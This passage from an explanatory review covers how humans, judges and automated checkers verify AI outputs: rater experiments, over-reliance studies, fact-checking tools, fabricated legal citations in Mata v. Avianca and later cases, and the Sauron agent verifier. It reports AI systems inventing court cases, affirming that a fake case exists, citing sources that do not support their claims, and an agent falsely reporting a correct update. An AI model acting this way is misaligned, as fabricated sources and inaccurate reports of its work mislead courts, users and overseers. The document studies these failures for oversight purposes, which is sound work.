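The researchers tried these on the three smaller models, using both maths sets and two of the factual sets, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The starting scores were 0.73–0.78 for maths and 0.63–0.69 for facts. The table gives the range of changes across all the models and sets.

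| Change to the justification | Maths | Facts |
|---|---|---|
| Restyling, three versions | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Comparison with alternative answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| Notes from a stronger model | Not tried | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Comparison with alternatives helped all three models on both maths sets. Much of the gain came from raters catching wrong answers they had first accepted. For Tulu's GSM8K solutions, raters caught 42% of wrong answers before the rewrite and 61% after. On factual questions, the comparison gave no consistent benefit. Its largest gain there, +0.036 for Llama on MMLU, was smaller than the gain from shortening the text.

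The stronger model's notes helped all three models on both factual sets. On MMLU, the raters caught 51% of Llama's initially convincing wrong answers, up from 29%, but still missed about half.

### Does maths expose its own errors?

The researchers attribute the difference between the two repairs to the subjects themselves. Calculations and deductions can conflict with one another, so inconsistencies reveal errors. A factual justification is a collection of separate claims, each of which has to be checked against an outside source.

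The explanation fits the dosing example from the first section. If two answers differ in the multiplication, the nurse can work out which is right, but if they differ in the dose per kg, the nurse still has to check the label.

Before they saw the alternative answers, however, the raters could read every line of each maths solution and still missed many of the mistakes. The alternative answers were outside information, so the experiment doesn't show that raters could find the errors from the solutions alone.

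*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) shows the same difficulty more clearly. In the study, models judged answers by Qwen3 8B with and without seeing the long reasoning that produced them. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the maths set was 140 MATH500 answers, half of them wrong. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

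| Judge | Facts, without → with reasoning | Maths, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 58.2 → 33.2 | 67.9 → 57.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 58.0 → 36.4 | 80.0 → 56.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.6 → 28.4 | 52.9 → 63.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 → 74.0 | 95.7 → 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 63.4 → 76.2 | 58.6 → 56.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8 → 84.0 | 63.6 → 62.1 |

Five of the six judges did worse on maths after seeing the reasoning, and the two clear gains among the stronger judges were on facts. If maths reasoning exposed its own errors, the right-hand column should show the larger gains. However, two of the five falls amount to only two or three answers, and the judges had to give a verdict without working anything out. The two columns also differ in the share of answers that were right. It was only 23% for the factual answers, so a judge who became more suspicious would tend to gain there.

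Despite those reservations, these results suggest that a reader who doesn't redo a written maths step can fail to notice that it is wrong. After seeing the reasoning, Qwen3 14B accepted 94% of the maths answers, although half of all the maths answers were wrong.

The stronger judges' gains on facts were fragile too. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and the reasoning, GPT-4o's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 88.0% to 51.6%, and Claude's from 90.0% to 55.8%. Tu and colleagues suggest that reasoning can stay coherent after an early false premise. In one of their examples, a model is asked who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video is. It puts the song on the wrong album, then builds a plausible story around a woman who wasn't in the video. The later sentences are consistent enough that a reader looking for a contradiction wouldn't find one.

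### When the samples agree

Comparing answers can expose some factual errors, so the other half of the explanation, which says it can't, is also too strong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this on science and trivia questions. They asked a model each question 15 more times and separated the errors that varied from those that came back every time. One method they tested rates an answer by how much the repeated answers disagree. On the same scale as before, where 0.5 is guessing, it scored 0.82 to 0.92 at distinguishing right answers from errors that varied, and 0.36 to 0.54 at distinguishing them from errors that never varied.

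Comparing a model's repeated answers works well on facts when the model is unsure and keeps changing its answer. It fails when the model has learned something false and repeats it, like the assistant that says 15 mg every time. It would presumably fail in maths too if a model misread a question the same way on every attempt. Its success depends on whether the error repeats, and the subject may matter mainly because it affects how often that happens.

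This only partly explains why reflect-and-rephrase failed on facts. Most of the factual errors may have been the kind that repeats. Or the small model doing the rewriting may have detected a disagreement but chosen the wrong answer because it had no way to check. The published scores don't show which explanation is right.

Tan and colleagues also found that larger models make far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, or slightly more. If that trend has continued, comparing a model's answers with each other will catch a shrinking share of its mistakes. Comparing them with a different model's answers is more useful, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B always gave the same wrong answer.

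### A stronger model is not a source

That low overlap may be why the notes from Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked. This model, which the researchers call an oracle, received the question, the claim and the full response. It judged the claim using what it had learned in training, without consulting documents or databases. Its instructions were to answer "not verifiable" when checking a claim required external knowledge.

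The result therefore shows that raters do better when a stronger model tells them which claims are false. It doesn't show that factual errors need a lookup, because nobody looked anything up. A rater who sees "incorrect" beside a claim can reject the answer just by trusting the note. The raters were smaller models that probably knew less than Claude did, so trusting the notes was sensible, but it doesn't show that they could check the claims themselves.

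The factual sets weren't purely factual either. MMLU includes maths and physics, and the instructions for splitting up a justification covered calculations and logical inferences as well as factual statements. Some of the gain may have come from Claude correcting bad reasoning.

The most useful missing test would put the same notes on the maths solutions. If the notes raised v_bal there at least as much as comparison did, the simplest explanation would be that help from a stronger model improves verdicts in any subject. A second test would have people judge the answers with passages from a reliable reference work in place of Claude's verdicts. Without that test, people get no note about a false belief that Claude shares with the answering model.

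## Fact-checkers with AI explanations, search results and evidence

Looking a fact up helps only if the reader can tell a good source from a bad one. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) studied how skilled people do this by watching 45 people judge live websites while thinking aloud. The participants were ten professional fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 first-year students at Stanford. They had five to ten minutes for each task and could go anywhere online.

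### Leaving the page

The first task was to compare articles about bullying from two American organisations of children's doctors. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians, which has an estimated 200 to 500 members, split from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. The College's article advises schools not to treat any group of students as particularly at risk, although studies find that gay students suffer more bullying. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable. Half of the historians wouldn't choose between them, and 60% of the students chose the College.

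The second task used an article on minimumwage.com, which argues that higher wages would raise food prices and cost jobs. The site belongs to the Employment Policies Institute, which calls itself a nonprofit research organisation but was created by a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels. In the third task, people had to find out who paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over its teacher tenure rules.

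| Average score (maximum) | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the College's site (2) | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Judging the Academy's site (2) | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Judging minimumwage.com (4) | 3.3 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Finding who paid for the lawsuit (4) | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

Most of the historians and students read down the page and judged what they found there. Seven historians commented on the College article's references, usually as a reason to trust it, and students liked its layout and lack of advertisements. The fact-checkers left the page after an average of 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to see what others said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this *lateral reading*. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, looked the group up on Wikipedia, and returned to the article after a minute and 20 seconds. He then recognised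 what the article's advice against singling out any group was aimed at, and said he would never have known this from the article alone.

The historians are expert readers of documents, but the information they needed wasn't in the document. Lateral reading isn't always quicker. On the lawsuit, the students were the fastest group, taking 1 minute 42 seconds compared with 2 minutes 8 seconds for the fact-checkers. But many students took the name from a partisan site without confirming it, while the fact-checkers studied the list of search results before clicking on anything.

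The groups were small, and the researchers chose the sites. In two of the three tasks, an organisation wasn't what it appeared to be, which is when leaving the page helps most.

### An explanation or ten passages

Most people have less practice at checking claims than fact-checkers, and an AI system can offer to do the reading for them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested whether that works as well as reading the sources. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and gave each person 20 claims to judge, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which people write claims to fool other players, and checking each one required at least two sentences from Wikipedia.

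One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten Wikipedia passages that a search program had found. A third saw a short explanation by GPT-3.5, which was given the same passages and gave the right verdict on 78% of the claims. The passages and the explanations helped about equally, raising people's accuracy from 59% with only the claims to 73% and 74%. People were much faster with explanations, taking 1.0 minute per claim instead of the 2.5 they took with passages.

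The averages combine claims that the model got right with claims that it got wrong, and the results for the two differ greatly. The table separates them for every group, including those who never saw the explanation.

| What people saw | Their accuracy when the explanation was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
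| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

When the explanation was wrong, people who read it did worse than people who had no help. Overall, readers were right 74% of the time and the model 78%, so there was no complementary performance, and readers would have done slightly better by accepting every verdict.

On these figures, people judge more claims correctly with explanations than with passages as long as the model is right more than about 70% of the time. Current models would probably exceed that easily on claims like these, but people might still accept two-thirds of their wrong explanations.

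People who didn't have the passages but recognized that an explanation was wrong mostly did so because it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the judge Charles Evans Hughes false, then said that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, just as the claim did. This local check works only when the model contradicts itself. People who also had the passages mostly relied on those instead.

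Si and colleagues then gave people two explanations from the model, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. This reduced over-reliance, but people also did worse on claims where the single explanation had been right. For example, one claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in baseball history for wins as a manager. The supporting argument put him third and the opposing argument put him fifth. Fifth is correct, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two arguments alone. Judging by the reasons people gave, they most often picked the side that seemed more convincing.

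Adding the passages to the explanation brought no statistically significant gain over either one alone, and people took 2.7 minutes per claim. Weighting the two columns by how often the model was right gives roughly 77% for this group, the highest of the five, but groups of 16 are too small to confirm a difference of a few points. People also didn't always use the passages well. One person read about several Bee Gees tours, found nothing about a total of eleven, and still judged it true that the band had toured eleven times.

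### Who opens the sources?

Chatbots usually give links, which readers have to open themselves. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested links and explanations together in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each of 308 people answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was right half the time.

| Theta's response | People agreed when it was right | People agreed when it was wrong |
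|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| All three | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

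However, 189 of the 308 people never clicked on a source. Although the sources were real and mostly accurate, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people click more.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions helped, but seven times in ten people accepted an answer that they could have rejected from the text in front of them. (The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, so those three questions may have differed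 in other ways.)

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made the evidence easier to reach. They showed 208 crowdworkers eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI system's verdict, a certainty percentage, and two documents that opened on the same screen with a click. People had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. The researchers varied whether the verdict was right, whether the stated certainty was above or below 50%, and what explanation people saw. One group read reasons for the verdict, another read reasons for the system's uncertainty, and a third saw only the verdict and the percentage.

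This time 64% of people opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In the group without a written explanation, 83% opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one. People seem to have used the explanation in place of some of the documents.

The explanations didn't measurably increase over-reliance. People used wrong verdicts 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with reasons for the verdict and 32% with reasons for the uncertainty, and these differences could be due to chance. All three figures are far below those in the study by Kim and colleagues, but the two studies aren't directly comparable, because people here could choose "do more research" without committing to the opposite answer. They also chose it for 27% of the right verdicts.

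The researchers withheld the names of the sources so that participants' opinions of particular outlets wouldn't affect the results, and told participants to treat all of the evidence as reasonably reliable. Many found it hard to trust anonymous documents. Some tried to guess a document's source from its format, its language and, most often, whether it contained statistics. One person wrote that they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had "actual numbers and data from respectable sources", though nothing on the screen identified a source. The historians had trusted the College's references in much the same way, although they could have looked the College up, which participants couldn't do with an unnamed source.

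### One claim at a time

Automated fact-checkers do both the searching and the reading. One of the claims used by Si and colleagues was "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." A typical program would check it in three steps:

1. It splits the text into single claims: "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune" and "Neptune has more than 13 moons". It has to replace "it" with "Neptune", or the second claim would make no sense on its own.
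2. It searches for evidence on each claim, either on the web or in a fixed collection of documents.
3. It labels each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough evidence.

One good page about Neptune's moons is enough to check the second claim. The first is harder to check, because a page about Voyager 2's visit doesn't establish that no other spacecraft has been there.

According to *ElementCheck* (2026), FActScore, from 2023, was the first method to check long texts in this way. SAFE, which followed in 2024, sends a series of Google searches for each claim and judges the claim from the short extracts in the results.

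Such tools do much worse on specialised material. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several of them on 621 sentences from research reports written by AI agents. Each tool had to label each sentence as supported or unsupported, and all the tools in the table ran on GPT-4.1.

| Checker | Correct labels | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | Negligible |
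| FIRE | 58.5% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval, one claim at a time | 83.4% | $1.16 |

The cheap tools rely on extracts, so they can miss the support for a technical claim, which is often scattered through a long document. When they find nothing, they tend to label the claim unsupported. SAFE recognised only 41% of the supported claims. DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own system, summarises whole documents and then checks them again with detailed questions. With GPT-5 it reached 87.2%. But earlier versions of its output had helped to revise the benchmark's labels, so the labels may be biased in its favour.

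A research report can contain hundreds of claims. Checking 300 claims at $1.16 each would cost about $350, or $63 if they were checked in groups of ten. Newer models have probably made checking cheaper, but they make writing cheaper too. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven models write false or misleading articles and an AI agent check them. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. Some articles cited real government agencies for claims that the agent couldn't settle without an expert or unpublished data.

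Much of the difficulty in automated fact-checking is finding the right evidence. Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, compared nine systems on four sets of claims. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 percentage points when they replaced the evidence a system had found with evidence that people had selected. On climate claims from social media, language models were less accurate with the passages a search had returned than with no evidence at all. The most accurate system on those claims, at 61.8%, was given only the claim, which suggests that the wording often indicates the answer. The best system on biomedical claims scored 0.70 out of 1 on them but only 0.31 on the climate claims, so a system that does well in one field may do badly in another.

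### Experts as auditors

Experts working alone struggled with the research reports as well. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked specialists to check claims in their own fields, and hid 143 claims with known answers among them. The specialists got 60.8% of these right. The researchers had made 120 of the 143 false, so someone who rejected every one would have scored 84%. Because only 23 were true, at least 33 of the specialists' 56 mistakes were false claims that they accepted.

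The specialists then reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and evidence, and changed their answers when the agent's case was stronger. The agent alone was right on 73% of the hidden claims. After the review, the specialists were right on 80%, better than either had done alone. They switched 32 of the 40 times that only the agent had been right, and kept their answer 19 of the 23 times that only they had been right. After two more rounds with stronger agents, accuracy reached 90.9%.

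This is the *DeepFact* study's most encouraging result for oversight, because it shows complementary performance on facts that need a lookup. The study had no comparison group that simply checked the claims a second time, but a second look doesn't seem to explain the gain, because the specialists corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had got wrong in the first review. The specialists followed wrong explanations far less often than the crowdworkers in the study by Si and colleagues, possibly because they knew the subject or because they had already formed their own view.

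### What a list of claims leaves out

A claim-by-claim checker can label every sentence correctly by its own rules and still pass a misleading text. One reason is that the source may be wrong. For example, a program that checks whether the Employment Policies Institute is a research organisation will find that description on the institute's own website. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a source can support a claim while being outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. Confirming that a cited document exists and contains the claim does not solve this problem.

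Omissions are harder to catch, because there is no sentence to check. A Los Angeles television station's report on the tenure lawsuit described a win for nine students. It didn't mention that an organisation founded by David Welch, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had hired and paid for the legal team. Every statement in the report could be true, and a program that extracts claims would find none about who paid the lawyers.

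A quotation can mislead in the same way. One claim in the study by Warren and colleagues came from a meme, which quoted a passage as saying that a windmill might never produce as much energy as it took to build. The original passage said this about badly placed windmills, and added that one on a good site could generate that much energy within three years. Warren and colleagues warn that explanations built from extracts could be very persuasive if somebody chose the extracts to push a false story. Their participants seemed fairly alert to this risk, but had only two documents to read.

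True claims can also mislead in combination. Suppose a report correctly states that a town appointed a new police chief in March and that burglaries fell by 20% over the next three months. A reader will probably credit the chief, but if burglaries also fell by 20% in every neighbouring town, the chief may have had nothing to do with it. If the report had said that burglaries fell because of the appointment, a program could have extracted that claim and looked for evidence. Here the reader infers the claim, so it isn't in the text for a program to extract. The accuracy figures for DeepFact-Eval and competing systems don't measure this kind of error, because the benchmark labels one sentence at a time.

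Lateral reading can uncover what a text leaves out, but the reader needs some idea of what to look for. In the lawsuit task, Wineburg and McGrew told all participants that the students had a legal bill of over a million dollars and asked who had paid it. The fact-checkers were good at finding the answer, but the task didn't test whether they would have thought to ask.

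## Cited answers and court filings with invented cases

A citation should make a claim easier to check by telling the reader where to look. After finding the source, the reader may also need to check whether it contains what the writer claims, whether it is reliable and whether it is still current, because a citation can pass one of these checks and fail another.

Court filings are a good place to study this, because opposing lawyers look up the citations and judges publish what went wrong. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) lists the mistakes AI systems make in legal work and the check that catches each one. The table builds on that list and adds a row for quotations.

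| Check | How to do it | Cost | Can a program do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Look up the citation in a database of decisions | Seconds, and free | Yes |
| Does it contain the quoted words? | Search the text of the decision | Seconds, given the text | Yes |
| Does it support the point? | Read the decision | Minutes to hours | Partly, with a language model that may be wrong |
| Is it still good law? | Use a citator, which tracks how later courts treated a decision | Usually a subscription | Mostly |

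The free lookup is on CourtListener, a database run by the non-profit Free Law Project. Developers can use it to check every citation in a brief against more than 18 million known citations. A citation that passes all four checks may still hurt the client's case, and Hicks leaves a lawyer who knows the client to judge whether it does.

### One citation, check by check

In 2023 ChatGPT produced the citation "Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co., 516 F.3d 1237, 1254 (11th Cir. 2008)" as part of an argument that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. The citation points to page 1237 in volume 516 of the Federal Reporter, third series, and names a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit.

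The case doesn't exist as cited. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), Judge P. Kevin Castel found that page 1237 falls within *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, which starts on page 1235. A program that only tested whether the volume has a page 1237 would accept the citation, so a citation checker also has to compare the case names.

A search for the name alone finds a real Supreme Court decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996). If a lawyer takes the wrong numbers for a typing error and replaces them, the citation passes the existence check but still doesn't support the argument. In the 1996 decision, the Court held that relatives can't claim damages for the loss of a dead person's companionship under the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on air travel. The decision doesn't discuss the bankruptcy rule, but the lawyer would have to read it, or at least search it, to find that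 out.

Even if the lawyer cites *Zicherman* accurately, for its ruling on damages, the lawyer still has to check whether a later court has overruled it. Reading the decision won't show this, because its text doesn't change when a court overrules it. In 2023, a citator would have shown that the Supreme Court had not overruled *Zicherman*. But by then the Montreal Convention had replaced the Warsaw Convention on many routes, so the lawyer would also have to argue that the old ruling applies under the new treaty.

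The reliability of a court decision is fairly simple to judge, since it depends mainly on which court made it. On the open web, a reader may have to investigate who is behind a source, as the fact-checkers in the previous section did.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because he had missed the Montreal Convention's two-year deadline. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote a response arguing that bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm's legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a "super search engine". He asked it to argue his position and then asked for cases that supported it.

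Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document, and they filed it on 1 March. LoDuca had checked it for style and grammar but had not read any of the cases.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases, and listed seven. The court couldn't find them either, and ordered LoDuca to file copies of nine decisions. On 25 April he filed what he presented as copies or excerpts of eight, six of which ChatGPT had invented.

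One of the six, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, would have failed a local check. It starts as a claim over the death of George Varghese and turns into a complaint by Anish Varghese about an overbooked flight. He files for one type of bankruptcy but is later said to be in another, and the text ends without a conclusion. Another invented decision cites itself as precedent. Lookups also showed that *Varghese* was invented, since its docket number and its page in the Federal Reporter both belong to other cases.

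Schwartz had looked up *Varghese* and failed to find it, but he didn't tell the court. Castel couldn't tell from the testimony whether this search came before the first filing or only before the second. Schwartz said he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get. By his account, he later asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real and got the answer that it existed and was available on two commercial databases. This answer was no substitute for looking up the case, because it came from the same system as the citation.

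On 22 June 2023 Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith. He imposed a single $5,000 penalty on them and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to each judge credited with an invented decision. He also wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when Avianca or the court first raised it.

### Counting the cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI systems. Robert (2026) reported in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* on 23 November 2026 that it contained 2,334 cases. According to Hicks, most of the cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

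Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists cases in which a court or tribunal found, or at least implied, that someone relied on invented content. An allegation by the other side isn't enough, although he makes some exceptions where nobody confirmed the use of AI. The content is usually a fake citation but can be another kind of AI-generated argument. The total therefore leaves out fakes that nobody noticed or that a court ignored. It also can't show what share of filings contain fakes, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants write with AI.

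Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools. The fourth-quarter figure covers only a little over half the quarter, and recent decisions may take time to reach the database, so the real fall is probably less steep than it looks.

Fake cases are the easiest errors to find. *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (Social Science Space, 2026) reviews incidents up to December 2025. Invented citations were the most common error, but misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

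A Delaware case from 2026 had this subtler kind of error. *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) describes a brief filed in January with fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The other side pointed these out five days later. The next day, the lawyer who had signed the brief admitted that he had used AI without verifying the citations, and filed a corrected version that kept the false statements but removed the quotation marks around them.

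The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for example, for the idea that the people who run a company almost always have money at stake alongside it. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using company funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. When the lawyer insisted that his authorities were real and supported his arguments, he was right only that they were real.

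Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports that he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500 personally and spared the firm.

### Why skip a check that takes seconds?

Lawyers may miss invented cases partly because reading every cited case takes much longer than checking that each one exists. For a brief that cites 40 cases, looking each one up might take 30 seconds, or 20 minutes in all, while reading each one for 15 minutes would take ten hours. Reading the cases would also expose any fakes, so a lawyer who skips the reading to save time may not think to look the cases up separately.

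Schwartz also testified that it never occurred to him that a case could be made up. He was careless, but assuming that cited cases were real had worked reasonably well before chatbots. Inventing a name, a volume, a page and a panel of judges took effort and was likely to end a career, so a detailed citation was decent evidence that somebody had seen the case.

Finding a case in a database shows that it exists, but failing to find it is less conclusive because the database may be incomplete, as Schwartz's was. He could have resolved the doubt by searching a better database, or left the case out.

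In both American cases, the lawyer who signed the filing relied on someone else to check it. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, and the Delaware lawyer left the citations to a junior attorney and a paralegal. By Hardwig's standard for testimony, LoDuca's trust was misplaced, because Schwartz had only passed on what ChatGPT wrote.

Some people may not realise that a citation comes from an AI system. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes an English prosecutor who cited a nonexistent judgment three times in a written decision to continue a case against a boy. The *Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. A chief prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later, and the error came to light only when the boy's lawyers received the record in October. The High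 Court held that the error hadn't changed the outcome.

If models keep improving, this problem may get harder in one way, because a lawyer who has looked up 500 citations without finding a fake has less reason to expect one in the next brief and will be more tempted to stop looking them up.

### What courts require

Rule 11 of the federal court rules already required American lawyers to check their legal arguments. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, its arguments have a basis in existing law. Delaware has a similar rule, and Will held that a lawyer can't meet this duty by relying on a paralegal, much less on an AI program.

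Some courts have added requirements that mention citations or AI directly:

- UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes a change to one American state's court rules, which now require filings to verify that the cited authorities exist and that the citations are accurate.
- The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* followed a 2025 motion in which a litigant had cited false authority.
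- The law firm Ropes & Gray tracks such orders. In one from November 2025, a Delaware magistrate required a plaintiff to certify any future use of AI, although there was no clear sign of invented cases in his filings.

Certifying that someone used AI on a filing doesn't verify anything in it, though it may prompt the other side to look harder. Requiring lawyers to verify that each cited case exists is more useful, and a court can test compliance in seconds. Checking whether the filing describes a case fairly takes the judge as long as it should have taken the lawyer.

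### Do the sources support the sentences?

An AI system that searches before it answers is less likely to invent a source, because it can link to a page it has retrieved. But the page may not support the sentence beside the link, and that is harder to check than whether the page exists.

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, an early system of this kind from DeepMind. The system searched the web and supplied each answer with a quotation from a page it had found. Human raters judged its answers plausible and supported 80% of the time on a sample of real search queries, and 67% of the time on questions that called for longer explanations. These scores rose to 90% and 80% when the system declined to answer the third of the questions on which its confidence was lowest.

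Commercial products did worse a year later. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) had people check answers from four AI search engines, including Bing Chat and Perplexity. About 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to, but only 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported, partly because some had no citation. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, so a reader's impression was a poor guide to which answers needed checking.

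Audits published in 2025 found similar problems in newer products. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 800 medical questions. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support from the sources cited, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one such statement. A language model did the grading and agreed with a consensus of doctors about 88% of the time, which is accurate enough to show a large problem but not to measure a small difference between two products.

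For the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists judged about 3,000 answers to news questions from four assistants in 14 languages and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. Those problems included missing and misleading attributions as well as sources that didn't support the claim, so the figure can't be compared directly with the medical one.

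Legal research tools search a collection of real cases, but UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found errors in 17% to 33% of their answers. The article counted an answer as an error if it was false or if it wrongly presented a source as support. One answer presented the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* as current law, although the Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The case exists and contains the standard, so only the last check in the table would have caught this error.

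All of these audits tested products that are now at least a year old. Newer products probably do better but still make some of the same errors. Hicks reports research by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that a court had set aside.

### Quotations that software can match

Requiring an exact quotation for each claim leaves the reader less to look up. Software can then search the source for those words, ignoring differences in spacing and line breaks. GopherCite restricted the model's output during quotations to text copied from the page. Before a judge sees the quotations, some debate experiments mark the ones that software has found in the source.

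This would have caught several of the errors in the court filings. *Varghese* attributed a passage on the purpose of the Montreal Convention to *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*. That case is real and the citation was correct, but the case doesn't contain those words. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) described another Delaware case in which a litigant attributed a sentence to a real decision, but the judge couldn't find the sentence in any case.

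The check works only if the system requires quotations. In the corrected *Leiske* brief, the lawyer had turned false quotations into false paraphrases, so the software would have had less to test than in the original. A system that accepts a claim only with a matching quotation would have rejected both versions.

A genuine quotation may still not support the claim. In a legal decision, it may come from a dissenting judge or from the court's summary of an argument the court then rejects. A reader can often check this by reading the surrounding paragraphs rather than the whole decision. Finding the quoted words in the source also doesn't show that the source is right. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the company's advertising.

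### Pointers that a program follows

Some claims can't be supported by quoting a sentence. If an AI agent has updated a budget, the evidence may be a number in a saved file. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) built Sauron, a system for checking this kind of work. It reads the final state of the files and the trace, a log of what the agent did and what its tools returned.

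In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies that it has updated the report. Sauron then tests a list of requirements in four stages:

1. An investigating model searches the files and the log with small queries. It proposes a claim, such as "the savings goal is $20,000", together with its type and a *source locator*, which gives the exact place where the evidence should be.
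2. A program retrieves whatever is at that location. If nothing is there, it rejects the claim.
3. If the claim is exact, the program compares it with the stored value. If it needs interpretation, such as whether a passage blames overspending on one-off purchases, a separate model judges it. That model sees only the claim and the passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning can't sway it.
4. The system accepts a verdict on the requirement only if the verified claims support it, and keeps a list of those claims as a receipt.

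The saved report listed $1,147 in spending at Amazon, but the account data in the log showed $1,832.48. Both figures appear where their locators point, so a reader can find the agent's error by comparing them. Sauron also counts a requirement as unmet if it runs out of time before finding enough evidence. Schwartz did the opposite when he kept the citation to *Varghese* after failing to find the case.

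Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 tasks with 2,586 requirements, which people had already marked as met or unmet. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron found 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of those it reported as unmet were correct. Gandalf, the best competing system, scored 94% and 90% on the same measures. Sauron cost about $298 in total, or 12 cents per requirement, compared with $388 for Gandalf. A grader that read only the agent's final response did far worse.

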